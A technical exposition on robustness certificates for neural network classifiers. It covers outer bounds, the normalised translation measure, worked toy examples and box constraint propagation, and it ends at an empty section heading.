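# Measuring the tightness of robustness certificates for neural networks

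## Certificates, outer bounds and the decision boundary

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network will keep its prediction for a given input if that input changes by no more than a stated amount. Researchers want such proofs because of adversarial examples, which are inputs, typically images, altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a trained classifier's answer. Many proposed defences held up against known attacks and then failed against stronger ones, a history that Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks. A certificate does not depend on how hard anyone has searched for a bad input. However, most practical methods overestimate how far the network's output can move, so the proof can fail for an input that is safe, and when it succeeds it usually covers a smaller neighbourhood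 than it could. Tightness describes how small this shortfall is.

### Two views of the decision boundary

The classifiers considered here give each class a score, called a logit, and predict the class with the highest logit. For an input $x$ with correct class $y$, the margin against a rival class $m$ is $z_y(x) - z_m(x)$, and the prediction is correct when all margins are positive. The perturbation set $B$ contains every input within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, in a stated norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each pixel may change independently by up to $\epsilon$, while under the $\ell_2$ norm, $\epsilon$ limits the Euclidean length of the total change. The exact image $z(B)$ is the set of logit vectors that the network produces from the inputs in $B$. The network is robust at $x$ if every margin stays positive over the exact image.

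The decision boundary consists of the points where the correct class and a rival have equal logits. In input space, which has one dimension per pixel value, it is a complicated surface. For networks built from ReLUs (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), this surface is made of flat pieces that meet at corners. In logit space, the boundary is the line $z_y = z_m$ for every network, and the complexity is in the shape of the exact image. Leino (2023) points out in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that two networks can share a decision boundary in input space while computing different logits. For example, doubling every logit doubles every margin without changing any prediction.

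A network with one input $x$ and two logits, $z_1 = \max(0, 1+x)$ and $z_2 = 0.2 + \max(0, x)$, is small enough to work out by hand. At $x = 0$ the logits are 1 and 0.2, so class 1 wins with a margin of 0.8. Increasing $x$ from 0 raises both logits equally, so the margin stays the same. Decreasing $x$ lowers only $z_1$, and the logits become equal at $x = -0.8$. This point is the whole decision boundary in input space. For $\epsilon = 0.6$, the exact image of the input interval $[-0.6, 0.6]$ is a bent line in the logit plane from (0.4, 0.2) through (1, 0.2) to (1.6, 0.8). The smallest margin on this line is 0.2, so the network is robust at this $\epsilon$.

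### Why exact verification is hard

Tracing the exact image was easy because the toy network has only two ReLUs. In general, the task is a search over activation patterns, which specify whether each ReLU is active (passing its input on) or inactive (outputting zero). The network is linear once the pattern is fixed, so checking whether any input with that pattern crosses the boundary is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. But $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) described this explosion and claimed that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a positive answer has a short proof that is quick to check, and that a fast general algorithm would also yield a fast algorithm for every other problem with such proofs.

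Katz and colleagues were right that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, but their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had used an input that violates the property as the short proof, without showing that its real-valued coordinates can be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange instead use the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. To show that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer, they turn a logical formula into a network. Each of the formula's $n$ true-or-false variables becomes an input between 0 and 1, and a pair of ReLUs computes its distance from 1/2, which reaches 1/2 only at 0 and at 1. The network adds up these distances and subtracts a penalty for each clause with no true term, so its output can reach $n/2$ exactly when some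 assignment satisfies the formula.

Strictly speaking, NP-completeness describes the problem of finding a bad input. Proving that no bad input exists is the complementary problem, which Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, shows is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) places the problem solved by complete verifiers, which are programs that end with either a proof or a counterexample, in the same class. The literature tends to call both problems "NP-complete", and the difference has little practical importance.

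Approximating the distance to the boundary is also hard. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove, for the $\ell_1$ norm only, that unless P = NP no polynomial-time method can guarantee a radius within a factor of $0.99 \ln n$ of the true distance, where $n$ is the number of neurons. At 10,000 neurons that factor is about 9. These are worst-case theorems, and trained networks may well be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues, for example, found that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs. Complete verifiers do finish on some networks. Many of them use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one, so even exact methods often rely on faster approximations.

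### Outer bounds: soundness and tightness

The approximation in question is an outer bound $\hat z(B)$, a computable set of logit vectors that is certain to contain the exact image. The argument for using one takes two lines:

$$z(B) \subseteq \hat z(B) \;\Rightarrow\; \min_{\zeta \in z(B)} (\zeta_y - \zeta_m) \;\ge\; \min_{\zeta \in \hat z(B)} (\zeta_y - \zeta_m),$$

$$\text{so a positive right-hand side for every rival } m \text{ proves robustness.}$$

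A negative right-hand side proves nothing, because the offending logit vector may be one that no input produces.

A method is sound if it certifies only robust inputs, and the inclusion above is enough to guarantee this. Tightness is how close the worst margin over the outer bound comes to the worst margin over the exact image. The whole of logit space is a sound outer bound, but it is useless because it certifies no inputs. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) call the exact image the adversarial polytope. They point out that a detector built on a sound bound flags every adversarial example within the stated $\epsilon$, along with some harmless inputs. Only the direction towards the decision boundary matters for the certificate, so an outer bound can be far too large in other directions and still give the exact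 worst margin.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer, so its outer bound is a box. In terms of midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, a linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ turns $\mu$ into $W\mu + b$ and $r$ into $|W|r$, where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights; a ReLU then acts on both limits. This method loses the dependence between neurons. In the toy network at $\epsilon = 0.6$, the first logit lies between 0.4 and 1.6 and the second between 0.2 and 0.8, so the worst corner of the box is (0.4, 0.8), with a margin of −0.4. No input can reach that corner, because $x$ would have to be −0.6 and 0.6 at once, so IBP fails to certify an input that is in fact robust. Even so, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes IBP as the method of choice for certified training, where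 the loss comes from an outer bound, because it is easier to optimise; tighter bounds are used inside complete verifiers.

A ball is the simplest alternative. A Lipschitz bound $L$ limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input, so if the input moves by at most $\epsilon$, the logit vector stays within a ball of radius $L\epsilon$ around its unperturbed value. The quick way to get $L$ is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers, which are the largest singular value of the weight matrix for a linear layer under the $\ell_2$ norm and 1 for a ReLU. Brau and colleagues call this product typically over-pessimistic. In the toy network, though, $L = \sqrt{2}$ is exact, and at $\epsilon = 0.6$ the ball still reaches a margin of −0.4, just like the box. The problem is the ball's shape, which allows the logits to move in opposite directions, whereas this network attains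 its full rate of change only where both logits rise together.

The third construction encloses each ReLU in linear inequalities. Suppose the input $a$ of a unit lies between $\ell < 0$ and $u > 0$. Its output $h$ then satisfies $h \ge 0$, $h \ge a$ and $h \le u(a-\ell)/(u-\ell)$, which together describe a triangle around the ReLU's bent graph. If $\ell$ and $u$ have the same sign, the unit is linear on the whole range and can be represented exactly. Wong and Kolter relax every unit this way, which makes the worst margin a linear program, and then bound its solution with a single backward pass through a modified network. Weng and colleagues replace the triangle with two parallel lines, which loosens the lower bound but yields explicit formulas. Unlike a box, the triangle relaxation preserves the dependence of both hidden units of the toy network on the same $x$. It produces a triangle whose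 corners are the ends and the bend of the exact image, and its worst margin is 0.2, the true value. The result is rarely exact for deep networks, because $\ell$ and $u$ for the later layers come from bounds on the earlier ones, and any looseness in those bounds carries forward.

### Radii, accuracies and attacks

The certified radius of an input is the largest $\epsilon$ at which a given method proves that the prediction cannot change. The boundary distance is the distance from the input to the nearest one that the network classifies differently. Because the method is sound, the certified radius is at most the boundary distance, and the ratio of the two is one natural measure of tightness. In the toy network, the boundary distance is 0.8. The linear relaxation certifies this full radius, while the box and the ball each certify 0.4.

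Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies at a stated $\epsilon$. Wong and Kolter, for instance, trained a classifier of handwritten digits with a provable error below 5.8% at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1, so its certified accuracy is above 94.2%. Correctness has to be a separate condition because a certificate only shows that a prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that a model that is confidently wrong about an input remains so throughout the certified neighbourhood.

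An attack can give an upper bound on an input's distance to the decision boundary. Projected gradient descent (PGD), for example, searches the perturbation set for an input that the network misclassifies. If it finds one at distance $r$, the boundary distance is at most $r$. If it finds none, the result is as inconclusive as a failed certificate, because a better attack might succeed. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that are correctly classified and truly robust, therefore lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) uses the term "certification gap" for the share of correctly classified inputs that have neither a sufficient certified radius nor a proven attack at the chosen $\epsilon$. Either a loose bound or a weak attack could explain why an input falls in this gap.

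"Tight" has a different meaning in randomised smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input. There, the certified radius is called tight because it is the largest that can be proved from the class probabilities under the noise alone. The actual distance from the input to the smoothed classifier's decision boundary may be larger.

### Why a verified region stops short

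The region a certificate covers can end well before the decision boundary because larger perturbations were not tested or because the bound is loose, and these causes are easy to confuse. For the toy network at $\epsilon = 0.3$, the box bound certifies robustness with a worst margin of 0.2. The verified inputs end at $x = -0.3$, although the boundary is at $x = -0.8$. Part of this gap exists only because no larger $\epsilon$ was tested, since the proof also succeeds at $\epsilon = 0.39$. The rest is due to looseness, since the proof fails from $\epsilon = 0.4$ onwards even though perturbations between 0.4 and 0.8 are safe. Both causes are already present in logit space at $\epsilon = 0.3$, where the box bound allows the margin to fall by 0.6 (its translation) but the margin actually falls by 0.3.

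A small $\epsilon$ is harmless if the application involves no larger perturbations, and if it does, one can raise $\epsilon$ and try again. Looseness is always a disadvantage, because even if it does not change the result at a small $\epsilon$, it reduces the margin available for certification at a larger one. In certified training, it also penalises the network for logits that it cannot produce, which Leino suggests may restrict the learned model more than robustness requires.

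A sharper Lipschitz constant does not always remove this looseness. Leino considers $\ell_2$ certificates for piecewise-linear networks, assuming that the Lipschitz bound is exact. Where flat pieces of the decision boundary meet at a corner, the points at distance $\epsilon$ from the boundary form a rounded surface, but the edge of the certified region runs parallel to the flat pieces and stays angular. At a corner of $d$ perpendicular pieces, the certificate rejects an entire cube of width $\epsilon$, although only the part within $\epsilon$ of the corner is too close to the boundary. That part is 79% of the cube for $d = 2$ and about 0.25% for $d = 10$, and some rejected points lie as far as $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon$ from the boundary. This is a thought experiment, not a measurement on trained networks, and a network with spare capacity can approximate the rounded surface with many small pieces.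 Leino also proves that any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce has some implementation, not necessarily piecewise linear, for which the Lipschitz certificate is exact. The same certification method can therefore be loose on one network and exact on another that makes identical predictions.

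## The normalised translation measure and how it is computed

A certificate either succeeds or fails, so it cannot rank two outer bounds that both succeed, or both fail, on the same input. To compare such bounds, Lee, Lee and Park (2020), in *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound*, measure how much an outer bound allows one logit to gain on another, averaged over all pairs of classes. They introduced the measure to compare a ball with the intersection of a ball and a box, and reported that the intersection reduced it by an average of 25% to 55% on three image datasets. The measure works for any outer bound over which one can minimise the difference between two logits.

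### The translation for one rival

For an input $x$ with label $y$, the translation for a rival class $m$ is

$$t_m(x;y) = \bigl(z_y(x) - z_m(x)\bigr) - \min_{\zeta \in \hat z(B)} (\zeta_y - \zeta_m).$$

The first term is the margin at the unperturbed input, and the second is the smallest margin in the outer bound. Their difference is the most the margin can fall within the bound. For the box bound on the one-input toy network at $\epsilon = 0.3$, this difference is 0.6, as found earlier. A translation is never negative, because the outer bound contains the unperturbed logit vector. The certificate succeeds when the translation for every rival is smaller than the unperturbed margin against that rival.

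If one outer bound lies inside another, its translations are no larger, because the minimum over a smaller set cannot be lower. The translation can therefore measure tightness for a fixed network, input and $\epsilon$. Like the certificate, it depends only on how far the bound extends towards the decision boundary.

One forward pass through the network gives the unperturbed margin. The difficulty of computing the minimum depends on the bound. For a box of logits, the minimum is the lower limit of $\zeta_y$ minus the upper limit of $\zeta_m$. For the triangle relaxation of ReLUs, it is the optimal value of a linear program, which Wong and Kolter bound from below instead of solving. Using their lower bound in place of the exact minimum makes the translation larger, so the certificate remains sound, but the measure then includes the error in that bound as well as the size of the relaxation.

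### The worst-translated logit

Lee and colleagues collect the translations for all rivals in a vector $t(x;y)$, whose entry for the label itself is zero. Adding it to the logits gives what they call the worst-translated logit, $\underline z = z(x) + t(x;y)$. This vector leaves the label's logit where it was and raises each rival's logit by that rival's translation. Its margins are exactly the worst margins over the outer bound:

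$$\underline z_y - \underline z_m = \min_{\zeta \in \hat z(B)} (\zeta_y - \zeta_m).$$

We can therefore check the certificate by applying the classifier's ordinary decision rule to $\underline z$. If the label still has the highest entry, no input in the perturbation set can change the prediction. Lee and colleagues define the verification error as the share of test inputs for which another class's entry equals or exceeds the label's, which is one minus the certified accuracy.

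The vector also has a use in training, because its cross-entropy is an upper limit on the loss anywhere in the outer bound. Cross-entropy is the standard classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. In terms of margins it is

$$L(\zeta, y) = -\log \frac{e^{\zeta_y}}{\sum_k e^{\zeta_k}} = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{k \ne y} e^{-(\zeta_y - \zeta_k)}\Bigr).$$

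The proof, which appears in the *Supplementary Material for Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound* (2020), takes four lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\zeta \in \hat z(B)} L(\zeta, y) &= \log\Bigl(1 + \max_{\zeta \in \hat z(B)} \sum_{k \ne y} e^{-(\zeta_y - \zeta_k)}\Bigr) \\
&\le \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{k \ne y} \max_{\zeta \in \hat z(B)} e^{-(\zeta_y - \zeta_k)}\Bigr) \\
&= \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{k \ne y} \exp\bigl(-\min_{\zeta \in \hat z(B)} (\zeta_y - \zeta_k)\bigr)\Bigr) \\
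&= L(\underline z, y).
\end{aligned}$$

The maximum can move inside the logarithm because the logarithm is increasing. The inequality holds because moving the maximum inside the sum allows a different $\zeta$ for each rival, instead of one $\zeta$ for all of them. The third line follows because $e^{-u}$ is largest where $u$ is smallest, and the last line substitutes the margins of $\underline z$. Since the outer bound contains the exact image, $L(\underline z, y)$ is also an upper bound on the loss at every input in the perturbation set.

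Lee and colleagues credit the result to Wong and Kolter, whose version covers any monotonic loss that stays the same when one adds a constant to all logits, including cross-entropy, hinge loss and zero-one loss. Their proof subtracts the label's logit from every entry, which makes each rival's entry the negative of its margin, and then maximises the entries one by one. With zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the inequality reduces to the certificate itself. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) states the same bound as the basis of certified training. The literature calls such losses "translation invariant", but that term refers to a common shift of all logits, whereas the vector $t$ shifts the rivals and leaves the label in place.

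The worst-translated logit may lie outside the outer bound, as Lee and colleagues note, because the minimum is computed separately for each rival class. Suppose there are three classes and the outer bound is a ball of radius $r$ around $z(x)$. Within the ball, either rival's logit can rise by up to $\sqrt2\, r \approx 1.41r$ relative to the label's, but if both rise equally, they can rise by at most $\sqrt{1.5}\, r \approx 1.22r$. The worst-translated logit raises both by $1.41r$, which no point in the ball can do. This makes the training loss somewhat pessimistic. It does not weaken the certificate, which has to consider each rival's worst case anyway because one rival is enough to change a prediction.

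For a box of logits, this particular pessimism disappears, because all rivals reach their worst margins at the same corner, where the label's logit is at its lower limit and every rival's is at its upper limit. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) uses this corner as its vector of worst-case logits. The worst-translated logit of the same box differs from the corner by the same constant in every entry, so the two have the same cross-entropy and the inequality in the proof becomes an equality.

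Both groups train on a weighted mixture of the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss, and increase $\epsilon$ gradually from zero. Lee and colleagues raise the weight of the worst-case loss from 0 to 1, whereas Gowal and colleagues found that stopping at one half worked well. Training therefore directly reduces the translations relative to the margins, so a translation measured afterwards comes from a network that has adapted to the bound.

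### The verification boundary

A translation has a simple picture in the plane of two logits. Lee and colleagues put the rival's logit $\zeta_m$ on the horizontal axis and the label's logit $\zeta_y$ on the vertical axis, and project the outer bound onto this plane. The decision boundary is the diagonal $\zeta_y = \zeta_m$, and the label wins against this rival above it. The verification boundary is a parallel line,

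$$\zeta_y - \zeta_m = \hat M_m, \qquad \hat M_m = \min_{\zeta \in \hat z(B)} (\zeta_y - \zeta_m).$$

The projected outer bound touches this line from above and never crosses it. If the verification boundary lies above the decision boundary, $\hat M_m$ is positive and the certificate succeeds against this rival.

The distance from a point $(a, b)$ to the diagonal is $|b - a|/\sqrt2$, so the verification boundary is $|\hat M_m|/\sqrt2$ from the diagonal. By the same formula, the unperturbed point lies $t_m(x;y)/\sqrt2$ above the verification boundary. For the one-input toy network with the box bound, the verification boundary is $0.2/\sqrt2 \approx 0.14$ above the diagonal at $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $0.4/\sqrt2 \approx 0.28$ below it at $\epsilon = 0.6$. These distances are between logit vectors and have no fixed relation to how far an image would have to change.

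Lee and colleagues draw such pictures for MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, and a two-class task that separates acorns from seashores. They also plot the logits of inputs found by PGD attacks, all of which stay on the permitted side of the verification boundary, as they must if the bound is sound. The pictures are easy to misread. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound* (2020), one reviewer asked why the region for the looser bound extends past the diagonal decision boundary. The part beyond the diagonal consists of logit vectors that the bound does not exclude, whether or not any input produces them.

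With more than two classes, each picture also shows the result for only one rival class. Lee and colleagues choose the most probable class other than the label, which has the smallest unperturbed margin but may not have the smallest worst margin. Suppose the margin is 1.0 against this rival, with a translation of 0.8, and 1.2 against another, with a translation of 1.3. The picture for the first rival shows a verification boundary above the diagonal, with a worst margin of 0.2, but the certificate fails because the worst margin against the second is −0.1.

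### Averaging over pairs of classes

To summarise the translations at an input in one number, Lee and colleagues let every class take the role of the label in turn. With $c$ classes, the normalised translation is

$$\tau(x) = \frac{1}{c(c-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} t_i(x;j).$$

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different classes, and a smaller value means a tighter bound. Lee and colleagues call the measure a "normalized $\ell_1$-norm" of the translation vector, since the entries are never negative and so add up to its $\ell_1$ norm. They normalise by the number of pairs, not by the size of the logits, so $\tau$ keeps the logits' arbitrary scale. A $\tau$ of 0.9 is small for a network with typical margins of 10 but very large for one with margins of 0.5.

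The letter $\tau$ can also cause confusion, because *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) uses it for "propagation tightness", which compares layer-by-layer boxes with the best possible boxes. In that paper, a larger $\tau$ means a tighter bound.

Because $\tau$ averages over all pairs, it can be computed without a label, but most of the terms do not affect the certificate. With 10 classes there are 90 ordered pairs, and the certificate for a given label uses 9 of them. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it uses 199 of 39,800. An improvement to the bound could lower $\tau$ by tightening only the other pairs, leaving every certificate unchanged. The full average also takes much more computation for bounds that require a separate optimisation for each pair.

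The two translations for the same pair of classes add up to something simpler:

$$t_i(x;j) + t_j(x;i) = \max_{\zeta \in \hat z(B)} (\zeta_j - \zeta_i) - \min_{\zeta \in \hat z(B)} (\zeta_j - \zeta_i).$$

The unperturbed margin appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves the width of the range that the outer bound allows for the difference between the two logits, and $\tau$ is the average of half this width over all pairs. Therefore $\tau$ measures the size of the bound. It does not depend on where the unperturbed logits lie inside the bound or how close they are to the decision boundary, so it cannot be used to tell whether the certificate succeeds.

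For the same reason, $\tau$ can understate the translation that could change the prediction. In the one-input toy network at $\epsilon = 0.6$, the unperturbed margin of class 1 over class 2 is 0.8, and the box allows it to range from −0.4 to 1.4. The margin can therefore fall by 1.2 or rise by 0.6, and $\tau$ is the mean of the two, 0.9. Only a fall can change the prediction, and the largest fall the box allows is a third larger than $\tau$.

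### The global Lipschitz case

For a bound built from a global Lipschitz constant, the minimisation has an explicit solution. Write the network as $K$ layers, the last of them linear, with weight matrix $W$ and bias $b$. Let $h(x)$ be the vector of activations that enters this last layer, known as the penultimate activations. If layer $k$ has Lipschitz constant $L^{(k)}$ and the input moves by at most $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, then $h$ stays within a ball around $h(x)$ of radius

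$$\rho = \epsilon \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} L^{(k)}.$$

The product stops one layer short of the output, so that the bound can treat the last layer exactly. For a point $h'$ in this ball, the difference between logits $j$ and $i$ is $(W_j - W_i)\,h' + b_j - b_i$, where $W_i$ denotes row $i$ of $W$. This is a linear function, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its lowest value on the ball is at the point reached by moving from the centre by $\rho$ directly against $W_j - W_i$. The difference falls by $\rho$ times the length of that vector, so

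$$t_i(x;j) = \rho\, \lVert W_i - W_j \rVert_2, \qquad \tau = \frac{\rho}{c(c-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \lVert W_i - W_j \rVert_2.$$

The translations and $\tau$ don't depend on the input $x$, and they all grow in proportion to $\epsilon$. An input is therefore certified if its margin against each rival class exceeds a fixed threshold for that pair of classes. Because $\tau$ is the same for every input, Lee and colleagues can draw $\tau$ for the ball as a single dotted line for each dataset.

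The pairwise formula is older than $\tau$. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) certify an input when its margin against each rival $i$ is at least $L_{\text{sub}}\lVert W_y - W_i\rVert_2\,\epsilon$, where $L_{\text{sub}}$ is a Lipschitz constant for everything before the last layer. They also give a coarser condition that replaces this pairwise amount with $\sqrt2\,L\epsilon$, where $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. The factor $\sqrt2$ arises because the worst move within a ball of radius $L\epsilon$ around the logits lowers the label's logit by $L\epsilon/\sqrt2$ and raises the rival's by the same amount. If $L$ is the product of the layer constants, the pairwise amount is never larger than $\sqrt2\,L\epsilon$, since $\lVert W_y - W_i\rVert_2$ is at most $\sqrt2$ times the largest singular value of $W$. In training, Tsuzuku and colleagues add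 these amounts to the rivals' logits before computing the loss, which is the same as forming the worst-translated logit.

Both forms remain in use. Brau and colleagues give the certified radius of a Lipschitz-bounded network as the unperturbed margin divided by $\sqrt2\,L$. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a check that uses a separate Lipschitz constant for each rival's margin.

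Even when the perturbation set is a ball, $\tau$ can vary between inputs if it is computed from a local Lipschitz constant. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, replace the global constant with one that holds only near $x$. They identify ReLUs whose output is certain to stay constant throughout the perturbation set, delete the corresponding rows and columns from the neighbouring weight matrices, and multiply the largest singular values of the reduced matrices. The resulting local constant never exceeds the global product.

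The method depends on the layer constants being true upper bounds. The usual way to find the largest singular value of a matrix is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, and rescales the result. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early can make the translation too small and the certificate unsound. Lee and colleagues run one iteration per batch during training, when the weights change little between steps, but iterate until convergence before certifying. Tsuzuku and colleagues derive a probabilistic bound on the remaining error and mention singular value decomposition as an alternative.

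### A worked example

A network with two inputs illustrates the formulas. Its hidden units are $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and its logits are $z_1 = h_1 + h_2 - 2$ and $z_2 = 0$. At the input $(1, 1)$, the hidden units are 2 and 1 and the logits are 1 and 0, so the network predicts class 1 with a margin of 1. The perturbation set is the disc of Euclidean radius $\epsilon = 0.3$ around this input.

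For the ball bound, the first layer multiplies $x_1$ by 2 and $x_2$ by 1, so its largest singular value is 2. The ReLUs have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The penultimate radius is therefore $\rho = 2\epsilon = 0.6$. The rows of the last layer are $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, and their difference has length $\sqrt2$. The translation is

$$t_2(x;1) = 2\epsilon \times \sqrt2 \approx 2.828\,\epsilon \approx 0.849,$$

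which leaves a worst margin of 0.151.

For the interval bound, the smallest box around the disc allows each input to vary by 0.3 on either side. The first layer turns these half-widths into 0.6 for $h_1$ and 0.3 for $h_2$. Both units stay positive throughout, so the ReLUs change nothing, and the last layer adds the two half-widths together. The result is

$$t_2(x;1) = 2\epsilon + \epsilon = 3\epsilon = 0.900,$$

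with a worst margin of 0.1. Both bounds certify the input, and the ball is slightly tighter. With only two classes, $\tau$ is the mean of two translations. Here the margin can rise by as much as it can fall under either bound, so $\tau$ is also 0.849 for the ball and 0.900 for the intervals.

The worst-translated logits are $(1, 0.849)$ for the ball and $(1, 0.900)$ for the intervals. The network cannot output either, because its second logit is always 0. The cross-entropy is 0.313 at the unperturbed input, and its upper bounds over the perturbation set are 0.620 for the ball and 0.644 for the intervals.

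The coarser Lipschitz condition fails on this input. The largest singular value of the last layer is $\sqrt2$, so $L = 2\sqrt2$, and $\sqrt2\,L\epsilon = 4\epsilon = 1.2$ exceeds the margin of 1. The condition allows for every logit change within a ball, including a rise in the second logit, which is constant. The pairwise form avoids this problem by using the difference between the last layer's rows.

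Interval bounds have a similar weakness, which does not appear in this example because the second logit is constant. Adding $h_1$ to both logits gives $z_1 = 2h_1 + h_2 - 2$ and $z_2 = h_1$, and leaves every margin unchanged. But the intervals computed separately for the two logits are now $[1.5, 4.5]$ and $[1.4, 2.6]$, so the worst margin between them is −1.1 and the translation is 2.1. As in the one-input toy network, the worst corner requires one quantity, here $h_1$, to be at both ends of its range at once. Gowal and colleagues prevent this by merging the last linear layer with the margin before they apply the intervals. The two added copies of $h_1$ then cancel, and the translation returns to 0.9. In terms of the definition, the merged calculation uses the image of the penultimate box under the last layer as its outer bound, which is smaller than a new box around that image.

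At the input $(1.5, 0)$, the original network again has logits 1 and 0. The ball bound necessarily gives the same translation as before. With intervals, however, $x_2$ now ranges from −0.3 to 0.3, and the ReLU sets the negative values to 0. Since $h_2$ is already at its minimum of 0, only $h_1$ can reduce the margin, and the translation drops to 0.6. The margin can still rise by 0.9, so $\tau$ is 0.75. The following table gives the translation $t_2(x;1)$ in each case, for an unperturbed margin of 1.

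| Bound | Input (1, 1) | Input (1.5, 0) | Input (1, 1), with $h_1$ added to both logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, pairwise form | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
| Ball, $\sqrt2\,L\epsilon$ form | 1.200 | 1.200 | 2.049 |
| Intervals, last layer merged | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.900 |
| Intervals, separate logits | 0.900 | 0.600 | 2.100 |

The ball is tighter at one input and the interval bound is tighter at the other, even though the network, $\epsilon$ and the margin are the same. Lee and colleagues give two reasons why a global ball is too large, and both apply here. The ball expands by the first layer's largest stretching factor in every direction, although this layer stretches $x_2$ by only half as much as $x_1$. It also keeps the negative values that a ReLU removes. At $(1.5, 0)$, the worst point in the ball has $h_2 \approx -0.42$, which no ReLU can output. The interval bound avoids both errors,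 but it starts from a square that is larger than the disc and allows both inputs to reach their limits at the same time.

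## How box and ball constraints change the translation

In the worked example, the ball gave the smaller translation at one input, and the box from interval bounds gave the smaller translation at the other. Both sets contain every activation vector that the perturbed inputs can produce, so their intersection does too, and its translations are no larger than those of either set alone. Box constraint propagation (BCP), the method for which Lee and colleagues introduced $\tau$, uses this intersection at the penultimate layer. In earlier layers, it also uses the ball to keep the box small.

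### Carrying a ball and a box through the layers

BCP starts with the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the input and the smallest box that contains this ball, in which each input coordinate can vary by $\epsilon$. Suppose that at some later layer the ball has radius $\rho$ and its centre is the vector of unperturbed activations $a$, while the box has midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$. Let the next linear layer have weights $V$ and bias $b$. The new ball has centre $Va + b$ and radius $L\rho$, where $L$ is the largest singular value of $V$. For the new box, BCP computes two intervals for each neuron $i$:

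$$\text{from the ball: } V_i a + b_i \pm \lVert V_i \rVert_2\, \rho, \qquad \text{from the box: } V_i \mu + b_i \pm \sum_j |V_{ij}|\, r_j.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the first interval, and ordinary interval propagation gives the second. The neuron's value must lie in both, so BCP keeps their overlap, from the larger lower limit to the smaller upper limit.

The interval from the old ball is at least as narrow as the one that the new ball implies, because the length of a row of the weight matrix never exceeds the matrix's largest singular value. Using this interval therefore removes some of the error from expanding the ball by the same factor in every direction. In the first layer, it is also at least as narrow as the interval from the box. The two intervals have the same midpoint there, with half-widths of $\epsilon\lVert V_i\rVert_2$ for the ball and $\epsilon\lVert V_i\rVert_1$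 for the box. If neuron $i$ has $n$ incoming weights of equal size, the interval from the ball is $\sqrt n$ times narrower. In deeper layers, the interval from the box can be narrower, for instance when many ReLUs in the previous layer are inactive and their intervals have shrunk to zero.

At a ReLU layer, the ball keeps its radius and its centre moves to $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$, while the ReLU acts on both limits of each interval in the box. This removes negative values from the box but not from the ball. Lee and colleagues also derive an interval from the ball, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i) \pm \rho$. This interval doesn't tighten the box if the box lies within $a_i \pm \rho$ before the ReLU, since a ReLU never increases the distance between two values. In a residual layer, which sums the outputs of two branches, BCP bounds each branch separately, then adds the balls' centres and radii and the boxes'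 midpoints and half-widths.

The ball can shrink the box, but the method doesn't use the box to reduce the ball's radius, which remains $\epsilon$ times the global product of Lipschitz constants. This keeps the amount of computation low. Lee and colleagues estimate that a training step takes about six times as many operations as in ordinary training, and on one CIFAR-10 network they measured 53 seconds per epoch, compared with 8 for ordinary training.

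### An inconsistency in the published formula

The paper's text describes the new box as the intersection of the two boxes, but the printed formula takes the larger of the two upper limits and the smaller of the two lower limits. This gives the smallest box that contains both, known as their hull. A certificate based on the hull would still be sound, but BCP's box could never be tighter than IBP's. In the first layer, the hull is the box from interval propagation, and every later hull contains the box that plain IBP would produce. At a ReLU layer, the hull could even bring back the negative values that the box is supposed to remove.

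The formula is probably a misprint. Huang and colleagues, who build on BCP, restate it with the smaller upper limit and the larger lower limit. The README for Lee, Lee and Park's code also describes the box as a way to cut off part of the Lipschitz bound, although it gives no formula. Checking the code is the only way to tell which version produced the published numbers.

### Minimising the margin by clipping and rescaling

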